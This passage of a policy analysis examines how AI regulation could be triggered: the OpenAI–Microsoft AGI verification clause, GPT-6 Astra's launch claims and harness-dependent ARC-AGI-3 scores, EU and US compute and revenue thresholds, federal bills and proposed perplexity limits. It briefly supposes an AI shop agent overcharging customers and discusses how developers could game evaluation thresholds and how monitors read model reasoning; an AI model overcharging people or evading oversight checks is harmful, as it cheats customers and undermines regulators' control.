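An auditor could check a profit of $100 billion more easily than a claim to general intelligence, but people could still dispute whether the milestone had been reached. If the test counts profit that AI could earn, and not only profit already in the accounts, it requires a forecast. OpenAI could also delay reaching the milestone by spending its income on the next model. Profit would also depend on rivals as well as on the AI's ability, as in Suleyman's test.

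In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by the company that it had reached AGI. Verification would end OpenAI's duty to share its revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft's right to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end upon verification or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products no longer depended on AGI and would last through 2032.

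Some invented figures show what the panel's decision might have been worth. Suppose OpenAI took in $60 billion a year and owed Microsoft 10% of it. If the panel verified AGI two years earlier than it otherwise would have, OpenAI would save:

2 × 0.10 × $60 billion = $12 billion

Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would recover roughly $3.2 billion of this through its shares but still be almost $9 billion worse off. Each company would have had good reason to hire experts who took its side.

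OpenAI did not explain in its announcement who would choose the panel or what standard the panel would apply. It described the panel only as verifying OpenAI's own declarations. That would protect Microsoft from a false claim, but it would do nothing if OpenAI reached AGI and did not declare it. That gap mattered little in this contract, because OpenAI stood to gain by declaring. It would usually matter more to a regulator, because a company whose legal duties began at AGI would rather not declare it.

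In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed. Two months later they announced new terms, which Microsoft (2026) said offered more predictability.

| Subject | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | Ended |
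| OpenAI's revenue share payments | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The announcement said that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) also concluded that the condition on revenue sharing had been removed.

OpenAI and Microsoft had billions at stake when they stopped trying to judge whether AGI had arrived, but they also had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud providers, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon. The change therefore doesn't prove that nobody can make that judgment. It does show that both companies preferred a date they could plan around to a decision they could not predict. Nobody found out whether the panel could have reached a verdict that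 both sides accepted.

### The announcements about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a little over four months after the new terms. At a press briefing that day, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He ended by welcoming the reporters to "the AGI era".

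News outlets reported this differently. Franzen wrote that the company considered Astra the likely onset of AGI. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide about Astra. The last two accounts fit Brockman's recorded words best, because he gave a personal opinion and did not take the chance to make a formal declaration when offered it.

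The outlets did not agree on the definition of AGI. Franzen used the charter's definition. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that OpenAI defines AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, a definition that requires neither autonomy nor success at paid work. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, the interviewer said that the meaning of AGI sounded unsettled, and Brockman agreed.

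If the charter's definition is the right one, OpenAI had a relevant test in GDPval, its own benchmark for economically valuable work. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials did not include a GDPval score. The public therefore had to judge the claim from other tests, most of which measure more specialized skills, though the missing score doesn't show that Astra did badly on GDPval.

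On 6 September Jensen Huang congratulated OpenAI and wrote that "AGI has arrived". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that in the same post he said OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips and that 400,000 more were coming. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such declaration of the year. OpenAI had a commercial interest too. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the launch came ahead of a planned stock market listing. Investors and officials can learn little from a claim that the speaker risks nothing by making and that may help to sell chips or shares, although these interests don't make Huang or OpenAI wrong.

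At the same time, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means the model could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to Fried, OpenAI had slowed the release to do more safety testing, and it limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. This designation is better evidence about Astra than Brockman's remark about AGI, because OpenAI had a written threshold and saying that the model had crossed it meant delaying and restricting the release.

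No government had confirmed that Astra was AGI either. Brockman said that American officials had reviewed the model and asked for no changes, but Constantin notes that the review was voluntary and that its rules say it is not an approval.

### A comparison with published tests

A week after the launch, the research organization AGI Society published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence for their claims. The paper compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed and finds that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

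The tests measure very different things. Turing's imitation game requires humanlike conversation, while the Lovelace Test requires a system to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. The Wozniak Coffee Test requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which a model without a body cannot attempt, but Google DeepMind's levels of AGI do not require a body. Astra's scores also varied, from 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, to 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra had not been tested on some of the proposed abilities.

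Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed one of the more useful criteria, which is that success at eight or more of ten quite different tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Two people could still dispute whether a system had done one of the tasks, but they could not change the pass mark after seeing the results. Marcus cited these tasks in response to Huang.

The AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalize and verify it. Crediting Astra with producing the proof would therefore overstate Astra's abilities, and an official who examined only released models would miss the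 more capable internal one.

Astra's best-known result, on ARC-AGI-3, raises a similar problem within a single model. The test consists of small interactive puzzles without instructions, so a system has to try actions, see what changes, and work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the test, evaluated Astra in two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which works with any company's model, and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning state between requests.

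Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), a Chinese commentary, explains the difference. The standard harness let Astra write notes and carry them forward, so it had to rely on whatever it had thought to write down. The other harness, which OpenAI supplied, also kept the working thoughts behind each move and compressed them when they grew too long. A person solving a puzzle over several days would notice a similar difference between rereading a page of notes and remembering the whole line of thought. On the puzzles that Astra completed in both harnesses, the OpenAI version ran more than three times as fast and used almost half as many tokens. (Huxiu gives its score as 98.55%, which leaves almost as large a gap.)

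With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This was striking because the test's designers had thought people might stay more efficient for a long time. OpenAI gave only the higher score in the opening of its launch post. But ARC Prize cautions that even a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI.

### Rules that name a model

Suppose a law imposed extra duties on any model that scored 80% or more on ARC-AGI-3. Astra would be exempt if tested in the standard harness and covered if tested in OpenAI's, even though its weights (the numbers that training produces) would be the same. A company that wanted to avoid the duties could submit the model in the standard harness and sell it in the better one. Even an honest company might wrongly conclude that its model was exempt if it ran the test before its engineers had improved the memory.

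Huxiu reports that in August 2026 OpenAI corrected the safety report for a product called GPT-Live because it had mistakenly tested one back-end configuration and released another. When staff repeated the tests on the released version, some results changed by a statistically significant amount.

Huxiu concludes that regulators should assess whole systems, meaning a model together with its memory, tools and permissions. An evaluator would publish a curve instead of a single score, showing what the model can do with no lasting memory, then with memory, then with web search and the ability to run code, and finally after hours of independent work. This approach suits AI managers. Claudius ran a better shop after it gained an inventory system and written procedures, and a rule that covered only its model would not have accounted for either change.

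But a regulator cannot test every possible system, because thousands of customers may connect one model to different tools, and many will change those tools every month. As a workable compromise, the developer could test the model in the strongest harness it sells or could readily build, and repeat the tests after any large improvement. A customer that added something much more powerful, such as control of a company's bank account, could then take on duties of its own. This would miss some dangerous combinations, but it would stop developers from escaping a rule by choosing a weak harness for the test.

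### Bans defined by their outcome

Some campaigners want to ban AGI and define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez (2025) objects that a law defined by an outcome cannot take effect until the outcome has occurred, and that after extinction nobody would be left to enforce it.

Under such a definition, a developer also can't tell in advance whether a project is legal. If a company asked two respected experts about its next model, one might put the chance that it leads to extinction at 1 in 50 and the other at 1 in 100,000. Testing the finished model wouldn't show the company who is right. A judge who had to decide before the launch would know no more than the experts, and better evidence might come only from the disaster.

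*What could a policy banning AGI look like*, the essay Hernandez was answering, asks whether this is a serious problem, since courts apply vague definitions all the time. Hernandez replies that society can survive the errors courts make in ordinary cases, such as confusing murder with manslaughter. She also expects an AGI ban to rely on fines, which a rich company might treat as a business expense. She compares this to multinationals that avoid most of their tax while staying just within the letter of the law.

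Hernandez conceded that her original claim was probably too broad after a commenter pointed out that most proposed bans limit computing power or chips. She was thinking more of campaign language than of draft laws. Her objection is also weaker when the harm is small enough to repair. For example, a court can wait until an AI-run shop has cheated its customers and then order a refund.

The charter's definition of AGI has a milder form of the same defect. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, no laboratory test can establish a system's effects on the world. A developer could not be sure on the day of release that it had built AGI, so a duty to get permission before release could not sensibly depend on that definition.

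### Precursors, panels, evaluators and dates

Hernandez would ban specific precursors, meaning abilities or conditions that make a disaster possible. Her model is nuclear arms control, which relies on measurable quantities, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, rather than a ban on "weapons that could end humanity". For AI, she suggests the abilities to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically, though only as illustrations. She would hold a developer liable for violating a ban even if it had been careful and no harm had followed.

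This solves much of the timing problem, because a developer can test for an ability in a sealed laboratory before release. But inspectors have no way to measure deception as precisely as they can weigh plutonium. A model's score may also change with its harness, as Astra's did. Another commenter on the essay compared the approach to the former American ban on assault weapons, which the commenter said partly targeted how guns looked and left more powerful hunting rifles legal. A list of precursors could likewise be clear but cover the wrong things. A third commenter suggested starting with an overly broad definition and narrowing it as knowledge improves. This would reduce that danger but restrict more harmless AI in the meantime.

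An expert panel could consider evidence that was not on any list drawn up in advance, but its verdict on AGI might depend mostly on who appointed it. Musser interviewed three people who could plausibly serve on one. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than today's models need. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it was faster than he was but did only things he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. All three have the same public evidence, so more tests might not resolve their disagreement. A panel would probably do better if it had to answer a narrower question, such as whether a system could keep a small firm solvent without help, and publish its reasons.

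Independent evaluators can answer even narrower questions. ARC Prize reported what Astra scored, under which conditions and how it compared with people, and the public could see both results. An evaluator can establish such facts without deciding what duties should follow from them, which should be a job for legislators. But evaluators need access to the model, and often to the company's best harness. A company that can refuse access or choose its own evaluator can still influence the result. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about an early warning threshold, but it relied on unpublished data that Anthropic had agreed to share.

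Fixed dates avoid all these disputes, which is why they suited Microsoft and OpenAI. Two companies can agree to stop sharing revenue in 2030 and adjust the price for the uncertainty. A government can't use a price to offset uncertainty about when a dangerous capability will appear. If the capability appears in 2028, a rule that begins in 2030 is two years late, and if it appears in 2036, companies bear six years of possibly needless costs.

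The clause on research methods in the October 2025 contract is a better model for regulators. Microsoft's rights to those methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. A law could likewise require independent audits once an evaluator found a specified ability, or from a set date if nobody had found it by then. A company that hid the ability or kept disputing the test could delay the audits only until that date. This works best for cheap duties such as reporting and audits, because a needless audit does much less harm than a needless ban.

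### Auditing profit and judging generality

AI that can run a business is an easier milestone to verify than AGI because a business leaves records. An accountant can check sales, wages and bank balances, and Andon Labs could report the losses in Make Me a Million-Bench to the dollar. Nobody can check generality this way, because someone has to choose the tasks, decide how much each one counts and say how many a system may fail.

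But an audit of profit answers only part of the question. Suppose an AI-run firm reports a profit of $120,000, while its parent company has given it $90,000 of free computation and $50,000 of advertising. If the firm had paid for these itself, it would have lost $20,000:

$120,000 − $90,000 − $50,000 = −$20,000

An auditor could find these subsidies in the parent's accounts. It would be harder to tell whether the agent or its owner made the important decisions, since people don't normally record the advice they give. The firm would need to log every human instruction and approval, much as Delaware's draft requires a signed record of every action by the agent.

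People would have reasons to misreport either milestone. A company that sells AI managers gains customers by saying that its agents run firms alone, while an owner who wants to avoid the duties of an AI-run firm gains by pointing to a human supervisor. Huang and OpenAI stood to gain from saying that AGI had arrived, and under the October terms Microsoft would have gained from denying it. An official could expose a false claim about a business by demanding records that contradict it, and signing false accounts is already a crime in many places. A false claim about AGI would be harder to expose because it may contradict only someone else's definition.

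Huxiu describes another change that companies are unlikely to announce. A firm that relies on AI may cut junior jobs, let old skills fade and drop manual procedures until it can no longer operate without the system. This could happen at a bank or a hospital before any model passes a recognized test of AGI. Officials could test for this by asking the firm to run for a day with its AI switched off, starting with a few branches or departments. If the staff could not do it, the test would show that the firm depends on its AI, even if no one had called the system a manager.

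## What laws and current proposals use as a trigger

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. The duties in these laws depend mainly on how much computation a company used to train a model and, in the American laws, on the company's revenue. None of the laws uses AGI or the ability to run a business as a trigger, so applying them doesn't require deciding whether AGI has arrived.

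| Law | Measure | Level | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute, or designation by the European Commission | More than 10²⁵ operations, or the criteria in Annex XIII | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, prevent theft | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute, then revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
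| New York's RAISE Act | Training compute, then revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Type of developer | Large frontier developers, a category close to California's | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

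### The EU's threshold and its wider criteria

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This is the closest the Act comes to AGI, but the definition is much less demanding, and the models behind ordinary chatbots easily meet it.

Stricter rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to judge, the Act presumes it of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, though it can argue that its model is an exception. A common rule of thumb lets a company estimate the number of operations before training starts:

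Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 15 trillion tokens of text would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, while training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the model's size and training data, how well it learns new tasks, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach in the EU market. The Act presumes that reach is high once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

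Autonomy and tools are much closer to the business milestone than compute is. A model that customers routinely put in charge of firms would rate highly on both, so the Commission could cite this as a reason to designate it. But the annex sets no level for autonomy, and the number of business users measures only how widely firms use a model. A model would therefore meet that criterion if ten thousand dentists used it to write letters, but not if a single company let it run all its operations.

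The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure as hardware and training methods improve. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed AI treaties, describes one plan for governments to meet at least once a year to revise such a threshold. Other researchers want revisions as often as every couple of months. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years, well below an unchanged threshold.

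### How the state laws use company thresholds

Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, notes that the California and New York laws use revenue only to define large developers.

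A large developer must publish a framework that includes the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risks, and California can fine it for breaking that framework. The law uses compute and revenue to decide which companies have duties, but lets each company choose which capabilities call for precautions. This gives some legal force to frameworks like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, though a company can still loosen its thresholds if it publishes the change and its reasons.

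SB 53 comes closest to the idea of an AI manager in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be a crime, such as theft or extortion, if a person did it. Theft by false pretences counts, so an agent that took payment by falsely promising to ship goods could in principle qualify. However, a single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

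New York's deadlines are shorter. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. These audits could partly solve the problem of companies testing themselves, but an auditor who checks whether a company followed its framework may not question whether the thresholds in it are right.

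The focus on published frameworks is partly a reaction to SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks in the United States and abroad. It is easier to agree on disclosure than on which abilities are too dangerous, and disclosure also costs companies less if the threshold is set in the wrong place.

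### What compute and revenue miss

Compute works well as a legal trigger because a company can estimate it before training, and an official can check the estimate against records of chips and electricity. Scholefield and colleagues point out that the alternatives are harder to use. For example, training data quality has no standard measure, and a model's design is difficult to reduce to a number. Revenue is even simpler to use than compute because companies already report it to tax authorities.

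A revenue threshold also spares small firms. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Scott Franklin, supporting a federal bill that bases its duties on developer size, argued that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". But sales don't reliably show what a company can build. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and $40 million in revenue could train a model above 10²⁶ operations. California would treat it as a frontier developer but would not require it to publish a framework.

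Compute thresholds are based on the idea that more training produces more capable models. In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. That extra computation happens while customers use the model, so it doesn't count towards a threshold on training.

A harness can also make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. Astra, for example, scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 in OpenAI's own harness with no further training. A modest model with good notes, a payment account and written procedures might likewise run a shop better than a much larger model without them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) therefore recommends that compute set only a minimum level of oversight, which officials could raise if tests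 showed dangerous abilities or if the system acted with a lot of autonomy.

### Three federal proposals

In early December 2026, members of Congress had three serious bills or drafts on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ most in what would prompt the government to act.

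Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organizations to evaluate models. The government could block a model it considered dangerous, but because the bill contains no binding federal safety standards, an official would have to justify the decision without citing one that the model had failed.

FPF reports that an earlier draft of the bill, the Great American AI Act, covered frontier developers only if their revenue was above $50 million, which would have left out the start-up with $40 million. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override several state laws, including three on frontier developers. According to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, the July version of FRONTIER narrowed the override to new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier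 models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. A plan to release the model would trigger the process, so nobody would first have to prove that the model is dangerous. Independent organizations would do the testing here too. The definition of "advanced" would be very important, because a model outside it would need no approval.

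The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous one. The Act would therefore cover a model that a company kept for its own research, which a rule triggered by public release would miss.

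SAFE would also let CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards and testing, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The other triggers above are levels, such as 10²⁶ operations. A limit on growth could apply to a company whose models were improving very fast even if none of them had crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. CAISI could also require a specified amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

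The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of the bill's other measures would start 18 months later. The White House's AI task force has set a simple deadline, giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### A series of limits measured by perplexity

On 30 November, in a proposal that OpenAI published, Altman and Brockman called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before it passed each successive limit.

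The suggested measure comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in AI comes mainly from training models to predict text better. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability of each possible next token. Perplexity measures how well these estimates match text that the model has not seen before. For a text of N tokens, let p₁ to p_N be the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

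Perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

Suppose a model gives the four words in "the shop opens early" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, with each word counted as one token. These multiply to 0.01, so the model's perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.01, or about 3.16. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely words. A better model might give probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.25, which multiply to 0.09, for a perplexity of about 1.83. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1.

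OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which researchers also call loss. With natural logarithms, the two models in the example score 1.15 and 0.60. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and a model in the range Pachocki describes would give it about 50%.

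Companies might, for instance, agree not to train a model below 0.70 until they had a better way to monitor AI behaviour. Pachocki's example is a successor to the programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Once researchers had developed one, the companies could lower the limit and attach another safety requirement to it.

A limit on perplexity has an advantage over one on compute because perplexity falls when a company finds a way to train a much better model with the same amount of compute. This matters because OpenAI's progress has sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

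However, perplexity does not measure how smart a system is "relative to people", which is what Altman and Brockman want to measure. Models overtook people at predicting the next token years ago, so a human score would not help set a limit. Nor does anyone know what a model will be able to do at a score of 0.70. Pachocki admits that he doesn't, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

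Stephen Downes, who writes a newsletter about learning and technology, thinks "evolving limits" amount to no limits at all. That is too harsh if companies must meet a demanding safety requirement before each step. But Altman and Brockman's plan is voluntary, and if companies can also decide what counts as a sufficient safeguard, Downes will be close to right.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures and offered to work with other companies on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, mainly because it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and teaches the model to solve scientific problems, write code and act as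 an assistant.

A trigger based on pretraining loss can miss substantial gains in capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stop at a perplexity just below GPT-4's, they could have made most of the next three years' progress without breaking the agreement.

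Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast models that anyone can download improve when perplexity stays the same. Among those trained to reason, models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best open models did overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75% of that speed. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money into reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries about this shift because reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. According to Lorica, Kaplan also thinks companies could find better ways to train models while they are at the cap.

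Companies could also game the measure, for example by changing how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models both give the word "shopkeeper" a probability of 0.25. The first treats it as one token and has a log-perplexity of 1.39. The second splits it into "shop" and "keeper", with a probability of 0.5 for each, so its score per token is only 0.69. The two models predict the word equally well, but the first looks much weaker and so further from a limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says differences in tokenization already make OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures hard to compare, because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word. Evaluators could fix this by measuring loss per character on the same text.

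Deliberate handicaps would be harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. If the model gave every word containing a Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, so no limit would ever apply to it. An inspector would notice such a crude handicap, but a company could instead make a model bad at predicting less obvious things that its customers don't care about.

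Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit is better than nothing, partly because a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They would combine it with other measures, which Pachocki's proposal also allows. Also testing the finished model after reinforcement learning would answer much of Kaplan's objection, but companies would then have to agree on which abilities to test.

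### A firm with a thousand online shops

Suppose a firm with 60 employees rents a leading model from a large AI company and builds software that lets it act as an agent. The agent chooses products, pays suppliers, buys advertisements and answers customers for 1,000 online shops. Each shop sells $80,000 of goods a year, or $80 million in total, and some of the customers live in the EU. The firm's employees look at a weekly summary but rarely overrule the agent.

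This firm has passed almost any reasonable version of the business milestone, but most of the triggers would apply only to the company that developed the model.

| Trigger | Would it apply to the model's developer? | Would it apply to the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Yes | No |
| EU Annex XIII criteria | Yes, if the Commission designated the model | No |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Yes | No |
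| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act | Yes, if the model is covered | No |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Yes, including liability for some of the agent's actions | No |
| Perplexity limit | Only if its base model reached the limit | No |
| Company safety frameworks | Yes, for the capabilities they list | No |
| Delaware's bill | No | Only if it volunteered and sold to other businesses |
| EU rules on particular uses | Not because of these shops | Yes |

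The state laws would not apply to the firm even if its sales grew to $600 million, because it has not trained a frontier model. Under Annex XIII, the firm would count as one registered business user of the model. Registering a separate company for each shop would add only 1,000 users towards the 10,000. The shops would not trigger a perplexity limit either, because the harness does not change how well the base model predicts text.

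The EU's rules on use are the exception. A firm that builds a system to deal directly with people must make sure those people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. If the agent also hired staff in the EU, stricter rules for "high-risk" uses could apply, including human oversight. The original Act set August 2026 as their start date, but in 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. Both sets of rules depend on a particular thing the agent does, so they would apply whether it ran one shop or 1,000.

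Suppose the agent begins to overcharge customers by an average of $3 an order, and each shop has 200 orders a month:

1,000 × 200 × $3 = $600,000 a month

That comes to $7.2 million a year, so the agent would take almost 139 years to reach the $1 billion damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk, even if a court treated all the overcharging as a single incident. Ordinary consumer law would cover the overcharging much sooner. Under SAFE, customers might also have a claim against the model's developer if the agent's behaviour was unintended, although the firm that wrote the agent's instructions seems at least as responsible.

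Now suppose the firm replaces the rented model with a smaller one that it downloads for free. The new model took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but a good harness lets it run the shops just as well. Its training compute is below both the EU and American thresholds. Unless the Commission designated it, its developer would have none of the duties for the most advanced models, even though the shops, their customers and the agent's authority would be the same as before.

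Toh and Jain's plan would do better in the first version of the case. Their scale of autonomy runs from 0 to 4, and an agent that acts for long periods with delegated authority is at level 3. That pushes it towards their strictest tier even if its abilities alone would not. The firm would have to identify itself, explain what it wanted the model for and accept a record of its use. But the plan works by controlling access to models. If the firm had already downloaded the smaller model and turned it into an autonomous agent on its own computers, nobody could refuse it access.

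## Whether staged thresholds give warning in time

Company safety frameworks, Reynolds' oversight tiers and OpenAI's proposed perplexity limits all add duties in steps as AI becomes more capable. They can prevent harm only if each step comes early enough. Officials need time to notice that a model has crossed a threshold, and usually more time to act, and AI keeps improving in the meantime.

### The evidence dilemma and the case for stages

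The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI changes quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about its effects on society. A government that acts too early may adopt rules that are ineffective or harmful, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to danger. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, but with more emphasis on how slowly evidence arrives.

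The experts had this problem with their own annual report. They published the first edition in January 2025. In October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they had to issue an update before the next edition.

Staged thresholds let a government impose light duties when evidence is weak and reserve heavier ones for when it is strong. This suits AI because the evidence about its risks is uneven. Researchers have robust evidence about AI-generated media and computer security, but for many future dangers they still rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A developer might, for example, have to report its test results once a model could help a novice with some steps of making a weapon. It would have to delay release only if a controlled trial showed that novices got much further with the model than without it.

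Early stages also build regulators' expertise. An agency that has spent two years reading incident reports will be better prepared to decide whether a company may release a dangerous model. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) also recommends that regulators run emergency drills to time how long it takes to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use.

Countries may also find it easier to agree on a rule before they know which of them it will restrict. Suppose two countries each think they have an even chance of leading in AI ten years from now. A treaty would cost the leader $10 billion in lost business, and would be worth $6 billion to each country because it makes a disaster less likely. Before either knows who will lead, each expects to gain:

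$6 billion − 0.5 × $10 billion = $1 billion

Both should sign. Once one country is clearly ahead, it expects to lose $4 billion and will probably refuse.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. A developer that trained a model above a compute threshold would face audits of the model, its security against theft and its management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A government that expects AI to remain safe gives up fairly little by signing such a treaty, because it expects that the pause will never happen.

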